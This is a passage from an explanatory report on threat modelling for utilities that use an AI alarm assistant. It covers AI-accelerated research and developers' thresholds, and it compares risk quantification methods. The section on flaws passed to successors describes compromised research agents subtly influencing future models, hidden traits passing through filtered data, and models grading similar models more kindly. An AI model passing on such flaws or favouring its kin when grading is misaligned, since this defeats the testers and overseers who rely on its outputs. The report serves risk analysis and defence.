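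If effort and software have both grown steadily, λ/β equals the logarithmic growth rate of software divided by that of effort. Researchers disagree about how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 a year, which differ partly because some cover only pretraining, the long first stage of training. If research effort grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, the rate they cite for the supply of AI chips, λ/β would be 0.92, 1.05 or 1.93. Whether the model predicts acceleration therefore depends on which estimate is used.

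AI currently supplies only part of the research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply λ/β by two other terms: the percentage increase in research effort when capabilities rise by 1 per cent, and the percentage increase in capabilities when software improves by 1 per cent. The product is the strength of the loop, and progress is self-sustaining only if the product exceeds 1.

A weaker loop can still speed up progress a great deal. If the number of researchers and computers keeps growing steadily, a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually makes progress twice as fast as it would be without the loop (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2), and the pace then stays at that level. So a company whose rate of progress has doubled has not necessarily reached self-sustaining acceleration.

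Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They found that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. A ten-point rise would multiply productivity by about 2.4 at 9 per cent per point, and by about 4 at 15 per cent. They think the figure has been increasing and do not rule out its reaching 15 per cent soon.

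### Compute, experiments and other limits

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

Suppose that research effort is the square root of the product of AI labour and computing power for experiments, and that computing power is fixed. When S doubles, R then rises by a factor of only 1.41. If λ/β is 1.2, the strength of the loop falls to 0.6, and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last instead of 7 per cent less time. It is not known whether labour and computing power can replace each other this well. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive.

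AI may also help with only some parts of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from 100 to 55. Even if that process became free, the total would fall only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration that results a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

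In reality, computing power can grow, because better models bring in revenue that companies spend on more computers. That second loop is slower, and shortages of electricity or capital could weaken it.

The acceleration could also be limited to tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. A team that expected this would review its estimates of cyberattacks long before its estimates of how quickly crews repair water mains.

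*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives more weight to the accelerating case. If AI fully automated research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the automated research workforce 100-fold. This would take about four years at the threefold yearly rate above, or two years at the tenfold rate.

### How much AI has accelerated Anthropic

Anthropic's own figures suggest that its model, Claude, does a growing share of the company's AI development work. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a September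 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these percentages.

None of these figures shows how much faster the models are improving. A researcher might use Claude for a quarter of her projects and still spend most of her time waiting for experiments to finish. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating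 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

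METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

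METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but is much less sure of this. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be running at 1.2 times the old rate. METR thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

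Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR also found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work and is not confident in that conclusion. A threat model could reasonably use a twofold speedup at Anthropic as its central estimate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and leave open whether other developers have sped up as much.

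### Research agents and the sceptics' case

OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A chart from OpenAI, which Willison (2026) reproduced, shows daily spending on coding agents per researcher rising from about $50 in April to about $600 in late August. The chart shows that researchers use the agents heavily but doesn't measure what they have discovered with them.

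Agents do much worse when a task requires judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to write its own paper, and the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results. They rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

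The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but kept pursuing unpromising ideas. Their automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly failed to fix them. This evidence comes from only two papers, the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and developers have since released better models. Even so, the agents were weak at choosing what to try next, which is probably the part of research that matters most for self-sustaining progress.

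*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers think agents currently reach only the low-hanging fruit. If so, each new agent would produce a burst of easy improvements, and agents would then contribute nothing more until a better one arrived.

Some evidence goes against this view. Anthropic had agents work on the unsolved safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work. However, people chose the problem, and it may have suited agents because they could check their own progress.

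Other sceptics question the figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts an earlier staff estimate that AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's findings appeared just before Anthropic offered shares to the public. Anthropic had a financial reason to welcome a report of rapid progress, although METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

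*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, found systems that modify themselves and keep the useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later changes. It found no proof that improvement reliably accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current tests do not show how much more productive a better AI researcher makes the next round of development. METR's figures do not show this either, because Anthropic's models, staff and methods all changed during the same year.

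### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

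OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year has one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of a whole research team.

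People can disagree about whether a company has reached such a threshold. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was low. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

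On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

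It is also hard to tell in time when the pace of progress has crossed a threshold. Suppose an index normally rises 1.2 points a month and new models score up to 4 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the extra gain takes more than three months to exceed that scatter, and the developer may train another model in the meantime. A threat model should therefore also track figures that change earlier, such as the share of accepted technical advances that came from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish that share, along with their spending on researchers, experiments and running AI for research.

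### Flaws passed on to successors

When a developer uses a model to write training code, produce training data or grade answers, the model's flaws can end up in its successor. *When AI Builds Itself* (engineering87, 2026) argues that this danger is more interesting than speed. An attacker could also introduce flaws deliberately. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code and data, so someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence future systems.

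Filtering the training data may not stop one model from passing its traits to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, even though the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models, so it is a greater concern within one company's line of models than between companies.

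Suppose each new generation has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a flaw that testers miss. If successors always inherit such flaws, the fifth generation has a 9.6 per cent chance (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>) of having at least one. A developer that produces a generation every three months instead of every year would reach the twentieth generation in the same five years, and the chance would be 33 per cent. If later tests independently find half of the inherited flaws in each generation, the chance levels off at about 4 per cent. That independence is doubtful if the old model helps to test the new one, since Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

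According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period at the end of November 2026. It starts after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, and until it ends the company will not use that model for research aimed at making later ones more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

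A longer wait also gives testers a better chance of seeing a flaw. If a flaw has the same chance of appearing each day and takes three weeks to appear on average, testers have a 49 per cent chance of seeing it within 14 days and a 94 per cent chance within 60. As with staged updates, a flaw that only a winter storm exposes could go unnoticed during either wait.

If an update to model A fails, the supplier can restore the previous version, but this does not help if that version has the same inherited flaw. The utilities' threat model should list which earlier models wrote code, produced data or graded answers for each version of model A, and treat them as possible common causes of failure. If model B's developer trained it on model A's output, the flaw could reach control rooms that use either model.

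### Expiry dates and triggers

Each estimate in the threat model needs an expiry date that reflects how much it depends on AI capabilities. If a team was content to review an estimate once a year at the old pace, the same amount of progress would now take nine months at 1.3 times that pace, six months at twice the pace and four months at three times. For the utilities, the entries might look like this:

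| Estimate | Why faster progress affects it | Expires | Reassess sooner if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that an attacker finds sensor readings that mislead model A | Better AI can help with the search. | After 4 months | A new model is much better at cyberattacks. |
| 0.2 faulty updates a year | The supplier may release updates more often. | After 6 months | The supplier changes its release schedule. |
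| Correlation between failures of models A and B | A new version may share data or ancestors with the other model. | When either model changes | Either developer starts training on the other's output. |
| List of off-label uses | A more capable version can do more jobs. | When model A changes | Staff report a use that is not on the list. |
| Chance that a storm cuts the engineer's telephone line | It has little effect. | After 5 years | The telephone company replaces its network. |

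Some events should prompt the team to immediately review every estimate that depends on AI capabilities. These include a developer announcing that it has met its AI research threshold, a capability index rising at twice its usual rate for two quarters in a row, and a developer using a new model to build the next one before it has finished testing the first. Anthropic's announcement of 10 November would have been one of these events, even for utilities that do not use Claude, because attackers may use Claude or Anthropic's competitors may make similar progress.

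The team should not keep using an expired estimate just because nobody has had time to review it. Until someone does, the team could use the cautious end of the estimate's range. For example, if there might be 0.2 to 0.6 faulty updates a year, the utilities would plan for 0.6. Managers who want to avoid the cost of extra precautions would then have a reason to pay for the review.

The utilities cannot observe most of these triggers themselves. Sarma and colleagues found that leading AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research is done by AI or how much AI-generated ideas improve their models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* ranks better access to this information first among three priorities for governments, ahead of finding ways to constrain an explosion and preparing for its effects. Until governments require such reporting, a regulator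 could allow model A in control rooms only if the supplier reports which models helped to build each version and when it finished testing them.

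## Putting numbers on the scenarios and reviewing the result

The figures for the 200 utilities are invented. A real regulator would have to get its figures from records, tests and expert judgement, then combine them into an estimate that someone else can check. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to model systemic risks but lets them choose the method. They could rate each scenario in broad bands, simulate it from experts' estimates, or build a network of probabilities that depend on one another.

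### Rating scenarios in bands

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses fault trees, event trees and similar tools to estimate how often a complex system will fail and how bad the results will be. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have used it for decades. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies the method because an AI model, unlike a reactor, has no separate parts with known failure rates.

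Their method, PRA for AI, begins with a list of the system's characteristics in four categories. The examples come from the alarm assistant:

- Capabilities: what the system can do, such as explaining an alarm persuasively.
- Domain knowledge: what it knows, such as which substations have no backup supply.
- Affordances: what its surroundings allow it to do, such as editing a repair crew's work orders.
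- Impact domains: where the harm would occur, such as public health or the electricity supply.

For each characteristic, assessors imagine the highest plausible level for this system while everything else stays the same. Suppose the assistant became as persuasive as the best engineer but no better at reading alarms. Operators would question it less, and its cold-spell error would do more damage. Wisakanto and colleagues think assessors often overlook such combinations of competence and incompetence.

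The assessors then trace pathways in both directions. Working forwards from persuasive explanations, they might find that an operator accepts bad advice and leaves a valve open. Working backwards from a district without power in freezing weather, they might find a different pathway, in which the assistant sends the only repair crew to the wrong place. They also consult a list of ways that harm can spread or grow, including accumulation, correlation and compounding, which leads them to ask how many other control rooms received the same advice.

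Next, assessors rate each scenario's severity on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood on a nine-level scale, from less than 1 in a trillion to between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1. For a long pathway, they estimate the chance of each step given the steps before it, then combine these estimates. A standard table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors who disagree widely compare their reasoning, and the team keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group of characteristics.

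Using the highest level prevents a serious scenario from being hidden by an average. However, a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same headline level as a system with thirty, so readers also need the table of scenario counts.

The method deliberately favours breadth over precision, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may not reach the same ratings. Their spreadsheet tool was still an early test version when they described it. They also say researchers still need methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems. A regulator using PRA for AI would therefore have reason to consider the 120 control rooms that share model A, but would have to estimate the correlation between their failures separately.

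### Simulating a scenario from experts' estimates

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, developed a more numerical method and tested it mainly on cyberattacks. It resembles FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), in which analysts estimate how often attackers act, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add an estimate of how much AI changes each figure. Their method has six steps:

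1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their cyber categories gave 560 combinations, so they kept a small set that was plausible, mostly supported by past incidents, and likely to show the effects of AI.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate these figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using incident records and an expert's review.
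4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually benchmark scores. As Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one.
5. Ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each figure from the experts' ranges and combines them. The results show how likely different amounts of yearly damage are.

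These invented figures apply the method to attackers who send false sensor readings to the utilities:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 3 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage each year | $0.6 million | $4.5 million |

No single figure more than doubles, but the expected damage rises 7.5 times.

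SaferAI gathers the estimates with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. For each figure, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. This reduces overconfidence, but one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity.

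To test whether expert review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person, and he had to recognise wrong figures for attacks without AI, which is easier than predicting how AI will change them.

Because experts are scarce, the researchers also gave a language model the profiles of five cybersecurity specialists and averaged its answers. The results closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. When the researchers based the estimates on a different benchmark of similar skills, the answers stayed within 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. All five sets of answers also share the same model's mistakes, so averaging removes few of them.

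*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the six steps to a set of cyberattacks. Nine experts took part in the Delphi study, which covered one scenario, and one expert checked the language model's estimates for implausible values. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI increases the risk across attack types, but for different reasons. In some scenarios it makes attackers more capable, while in others it lets them attack more often or allows less skilled people to take part. A utility could use this distinction to choose a safeguard, such as limiting the number of requests to counter frequent attempts, or adding a separate pressure gauge to counter convincing false readings. The increases are estimates by experts and a language model, and nobody has observed them in attack records.

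Murray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses that matter for systemic risk. They do not model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Their ranges also describe uncertainty about average damage, so the method probably underestimates rare, enormous losses, such as one attack that disables 40 utilities. They recommend modelling those losses separately. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. It therefore suits the false sensor readings better than the slow repairs in poorer districts.

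### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which an arrow from one event to another means the chance of the second depends on whether the first has happened. Several researchers who worked on the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues have proposed using such networks to judge when AI-enabled cyber threats cross a threshold that should trigger action, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

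A small network for one control room has arrows from the weather to the assistant's advice and to the operator's reaction. Its figures are invented.

| | Calm month | Stormy month |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of dangerous advice | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the operator follows it | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of harm | 0.2% | 6% |

The average chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 6, or 0.78 per cent a month. An analyst who ignored the weather would multiply the average chance of dangerous advice (1.9 per cent) by the average chance that an operator follows it (24 per cent) and get 0.46 per cent.

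Suppose the regulator suspends any version of the assistant whose monthly chance of harm exceeds 1 per cent. A replay of old alarms then shows that a new version gives dangerous advice in 20 per cent of stormy months. With that one change, the network gives a monthly chance of harm of 1.38 per cent, so the regulator suspends the version before a storm arrives. The regulator can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If harm has occurred and nobody has recorded the weather, there is a 77 per cent chance that the month was stormy.

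Networks become unwieldy as they grow. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, can need 1,024 probabilities. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly represent feedback, such as that between outages, automation and operators' skills. A team can work around this by giving each year its own set of events, with this year's outage affecting next year's automation, but a 20-year model would then need 20 copies of the network. STPA, which needs no probabilities, may be a better starting point for harms that involve feedback.

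### The storm scenario with ranges

The event tree for a faulty update to model A multiplied three single figures (0.2, 30 per cent and 50 per cent) to put an unnoticed fault during a storm at 0.03 a year. Experts who were candid about their uncertainty might give ranges instead:

| | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates a year | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody notices | 10% | 60% | 6 |
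| Chance of coinciding with a storm | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Yearly frequency of all three | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 300 |

The worst outcome could therefore happen once in 2,000 years or once in about seven.

A simulation usually gives a narrower range, because three independent figures are unlikely to be all very low or all very high. Suppose the experts are 90 per cent sure of each range, and the simulation draws each figure separately from a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. Then 90 per cent of the results fall between about 0.0016 and 0.046 a year, a 28-fold range.

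This narrowing is justified only if the three figures are independent. A supplier in a hurry might release more faulty updates and do less testing on storm alarms, which would raise two of the figures at once. If all three rise and fall together, the range is again 300-fold. Murray and colleagues partly address this by taking all the figures in each run from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together.

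Some decisions can be the same anywhere in the 300-fold range. Suppose that each such night would cost $100 million and that any of the precautions below would prevent it entirely. A precaution is then worth its cost if the yearly frequency of such nights is higher than the precaution's yearly cost divided by $100 million.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Worth it above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
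| Replay old storm alarms through every update | $40,000 | 0.0004 a year | Worth it across the whole range |
| Keep extra engineers on call during storms | $1.5 million | 0.015 a year | Depends on the true frequency |
| Install a second control system at all 120 utilities | $25 million | 0.25 a year | Not worth it for this scenario alone |

Only the decision about engineers needs better evidence. If the supplier's records show 0.2 faulty updates a year and operators miss 30 per cent of them in a drill, the engineers are worth paying for provided that more than a quarter of the unnoticed faults coincide with a storm. Replaying old alarms would help to estimate that share.

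An analyst can also use the range to compare precautions. Halving the chance that nobody notices a fault halves the final frequency, wherever in the range it lies, so it is always better than cutting the number of faulty updates by a third at the same cost.

A limit of, say, one such night in 100 years, or 0.01 a year, lies well inside the range, so we can't tell from the range whether the assistant meets it. The regulator would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. The assistant fails if the supplier must show that even the high estimate is below the limit, but passes if the regulator must show that even the low estimate is above it.

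Some safety requirements should not depend on an estimate. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They note that such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models because the models are opaque. The utilities can still guarantee some things about the equipment around the model, for example that the assistant has no connection to the valves.

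### What experts estimate for AI as a whole

One broad set of expert estimates comes from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi survey of 272 people, including academics, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. They considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons development, and estimated how likely each was to cause each of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm like the collapse of democratic norms.

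The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. When they assumed that organisations and governments would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they still put five above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. They put all 24 above 5 per cent.

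These figures are easy to misread. The definition of catastrophic covers very different outcomes, and a few hurricanes have each caused more than $100 billion in damage. The published probabilities are averages, which a minority of very high answers can raise. The risks also overlap, since a cyberattack might involve both dangerous capabilities and competition between companies. With 18 risks that each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>), but 10 per cent if they always occurred together. The separate estimates do not show which is closer to the truth.

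The survey is therefore better evidence that many specialists consider large harms plausible than of how often those harms will happen. It is also useful for comparing the two scenarios, because the same people answered questions about both. A utility could not use any of the 24 figures as the chance that its own assistant will fail.

### Disputes among risk modellers

Jackson and colleagues drew many of their open questions from a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. One is which kinds of AI risk call for fault trees, Bayesian networks or another model structure. There is no consensus on this, and results from different structures are hard to compare. Many participants thought the field should use several models and compare them, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank three precautions in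 the same order, which is often all a regulator needs. But matching results are less reassuring if the models share an assumption, such as that storms and faults are independent, because they will all make the same mistake if it is wrong.

Participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. More detail can show which step to protect, but every added step needs another estimate, and some participants doubted that the available data justified the extra detail.

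No team can model every scenario, and there is no accepted test for when a set is large enough, so participants suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds. If the regulator has modelled the storm and the false sensor readings, but not operators using the assistant to write switching orders, its total leaves out one way an electrician could die. The regulator can still use the total to compare precautions, but not to declare the assistant safe.

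The workshop discussed whether people with a strong record of general forecasting could provide estimates in place of scarce specialists, but did not settle whether they can judge highly technical steps. Language models could also provide estimates, but they may closely resemble the system under assessment, which is a problem. Policymakers may also distrust their estimates, even if they are accurate.

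The participants found validation hardest because the catastrophes have not happened. Analysts can check whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the inputs, and can test individual steps by experiment, for instance by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Most participants wanted updates when new evidence appears, as well as on any fixed schedule.

The paper leaves bias and labour market effects out of scope. This omission matters less for the slow repairs in poorer districts, because utilities already record repair times. The regulator can measure the delay with ordinary statistics and needs expert judgement mainly to link delays to deaths. Effects on employment are harder to estimate because many other things also affect employment.

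### The case against numbers

Critics have good reason to distrust these estimates, because a frequency of 0.03 a year looks like a measurement, and a manager may not realise that it is the product of three guesses. Ranges and bands partly solve this problem. Murray and colleagues add that verbal estimates have a worse fault, because nobody can disprove a prediction of "significantly" more damage. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and none appears, the modellers have to explain why.

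That reply works only if someone can test the prediction within a useful time. Even if the storm scenario happened 0.15 times a year, the regulator would have a 22 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years. It would need 20 years without one to rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Testing the separate parts is quicker. Six years without a faulty update would rule out a rate of 0.5 a year, and a series of drills could measure how often operators miss a fault.

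Another objection is that AI has no long history from which to calculate failure rates. The nuclear industry faced a similar problem. In its 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller events and estimated the probability of each. But engineers know most of the ways a pump can fail, whereas a new version of an AI model may fail in a way that nobody has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They reply that waiting for evidence has downsides too, and that a rough estimate is enough when the potential harm is very large. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected 100 deaths, and even if the estimate is ten times too high, the risk deserves attention. This is a good argument for examining the scenarios on the list, but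 the list may still be missing others.

Developers can also game estimates. A developer that must stay below a limit could lower its estimate without lowering the risk, by choosing mild scenarios, sympathetic experts or a benchmark on which its model does badly. Workshop participants proposed that outside evaluators check developers' risk models, and that no organisation both provide services to a developer and audit it. A regulator could also fix the scenarios and the limit before anyone makes an estimate. Independent review is a better response to gaming than avoiding numbers, because developers can just as easily understate risk in a verbal rating, which gives a reviewer fewer assumptions to examine.

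Regulators can also use numbers to compare AI with other technologies. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No current method could show that an AI system meets such a standard.

### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who did not build the threat model should review it. The first four signs below point to the omissions most likely to hide a systemic risk, and the last two concern the quality of the estimates.

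| Warning sign | What the team may have missed | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The team multiplied average probabilities, or its simulation drew every figure separately. | Correlation | Rerun the estimate with all the figures high together. For the storm scenario, the high end rises from 0.046 to 0.15 a year. |
| Every scenario starts with a single event, or covers only the next 12 months. | Slow harms | Try to enter six deaths a year from late repairs, spread across 120 utilities. If the entry does not fit, the scope is too narrow. |
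| The team multiplied the chance that the assistant fails by the chance that its fallback fails. | A shared dependence | For each system, list the model, cloud region, sensors, power supply and telephone network. Look for anything that appears twice. |
| Estimates have no expiry date, model version or trigger for reassessment. | Changes in the AI system or its use | Ask which estimates would change if the supplier replaced model A tomorrow. |
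| The total leaves out scenarios for which nobody could estimate a probability. | Part of the risk | Label the total a lower bound and list the missing scenarios beside it. |
| All the estimates come from the supplier's staff, or from one language model. | Shared bias | Ask an independent group to repeat the three estimates that affect the decision most. |

A warning sign does not prove that an estimate is wrong. An assistant and its fallback may fail independently if they have different sensors, suppliers and power sources, but the team should be able to show evidence of this. If it cannot, the reviewer should correct the estimate and reopen the decisions that relied on it. For example, managers who refused to pay for extra engineers because the estimate was 0.01 a year should reconsider if the corrected range reaches 0.15.
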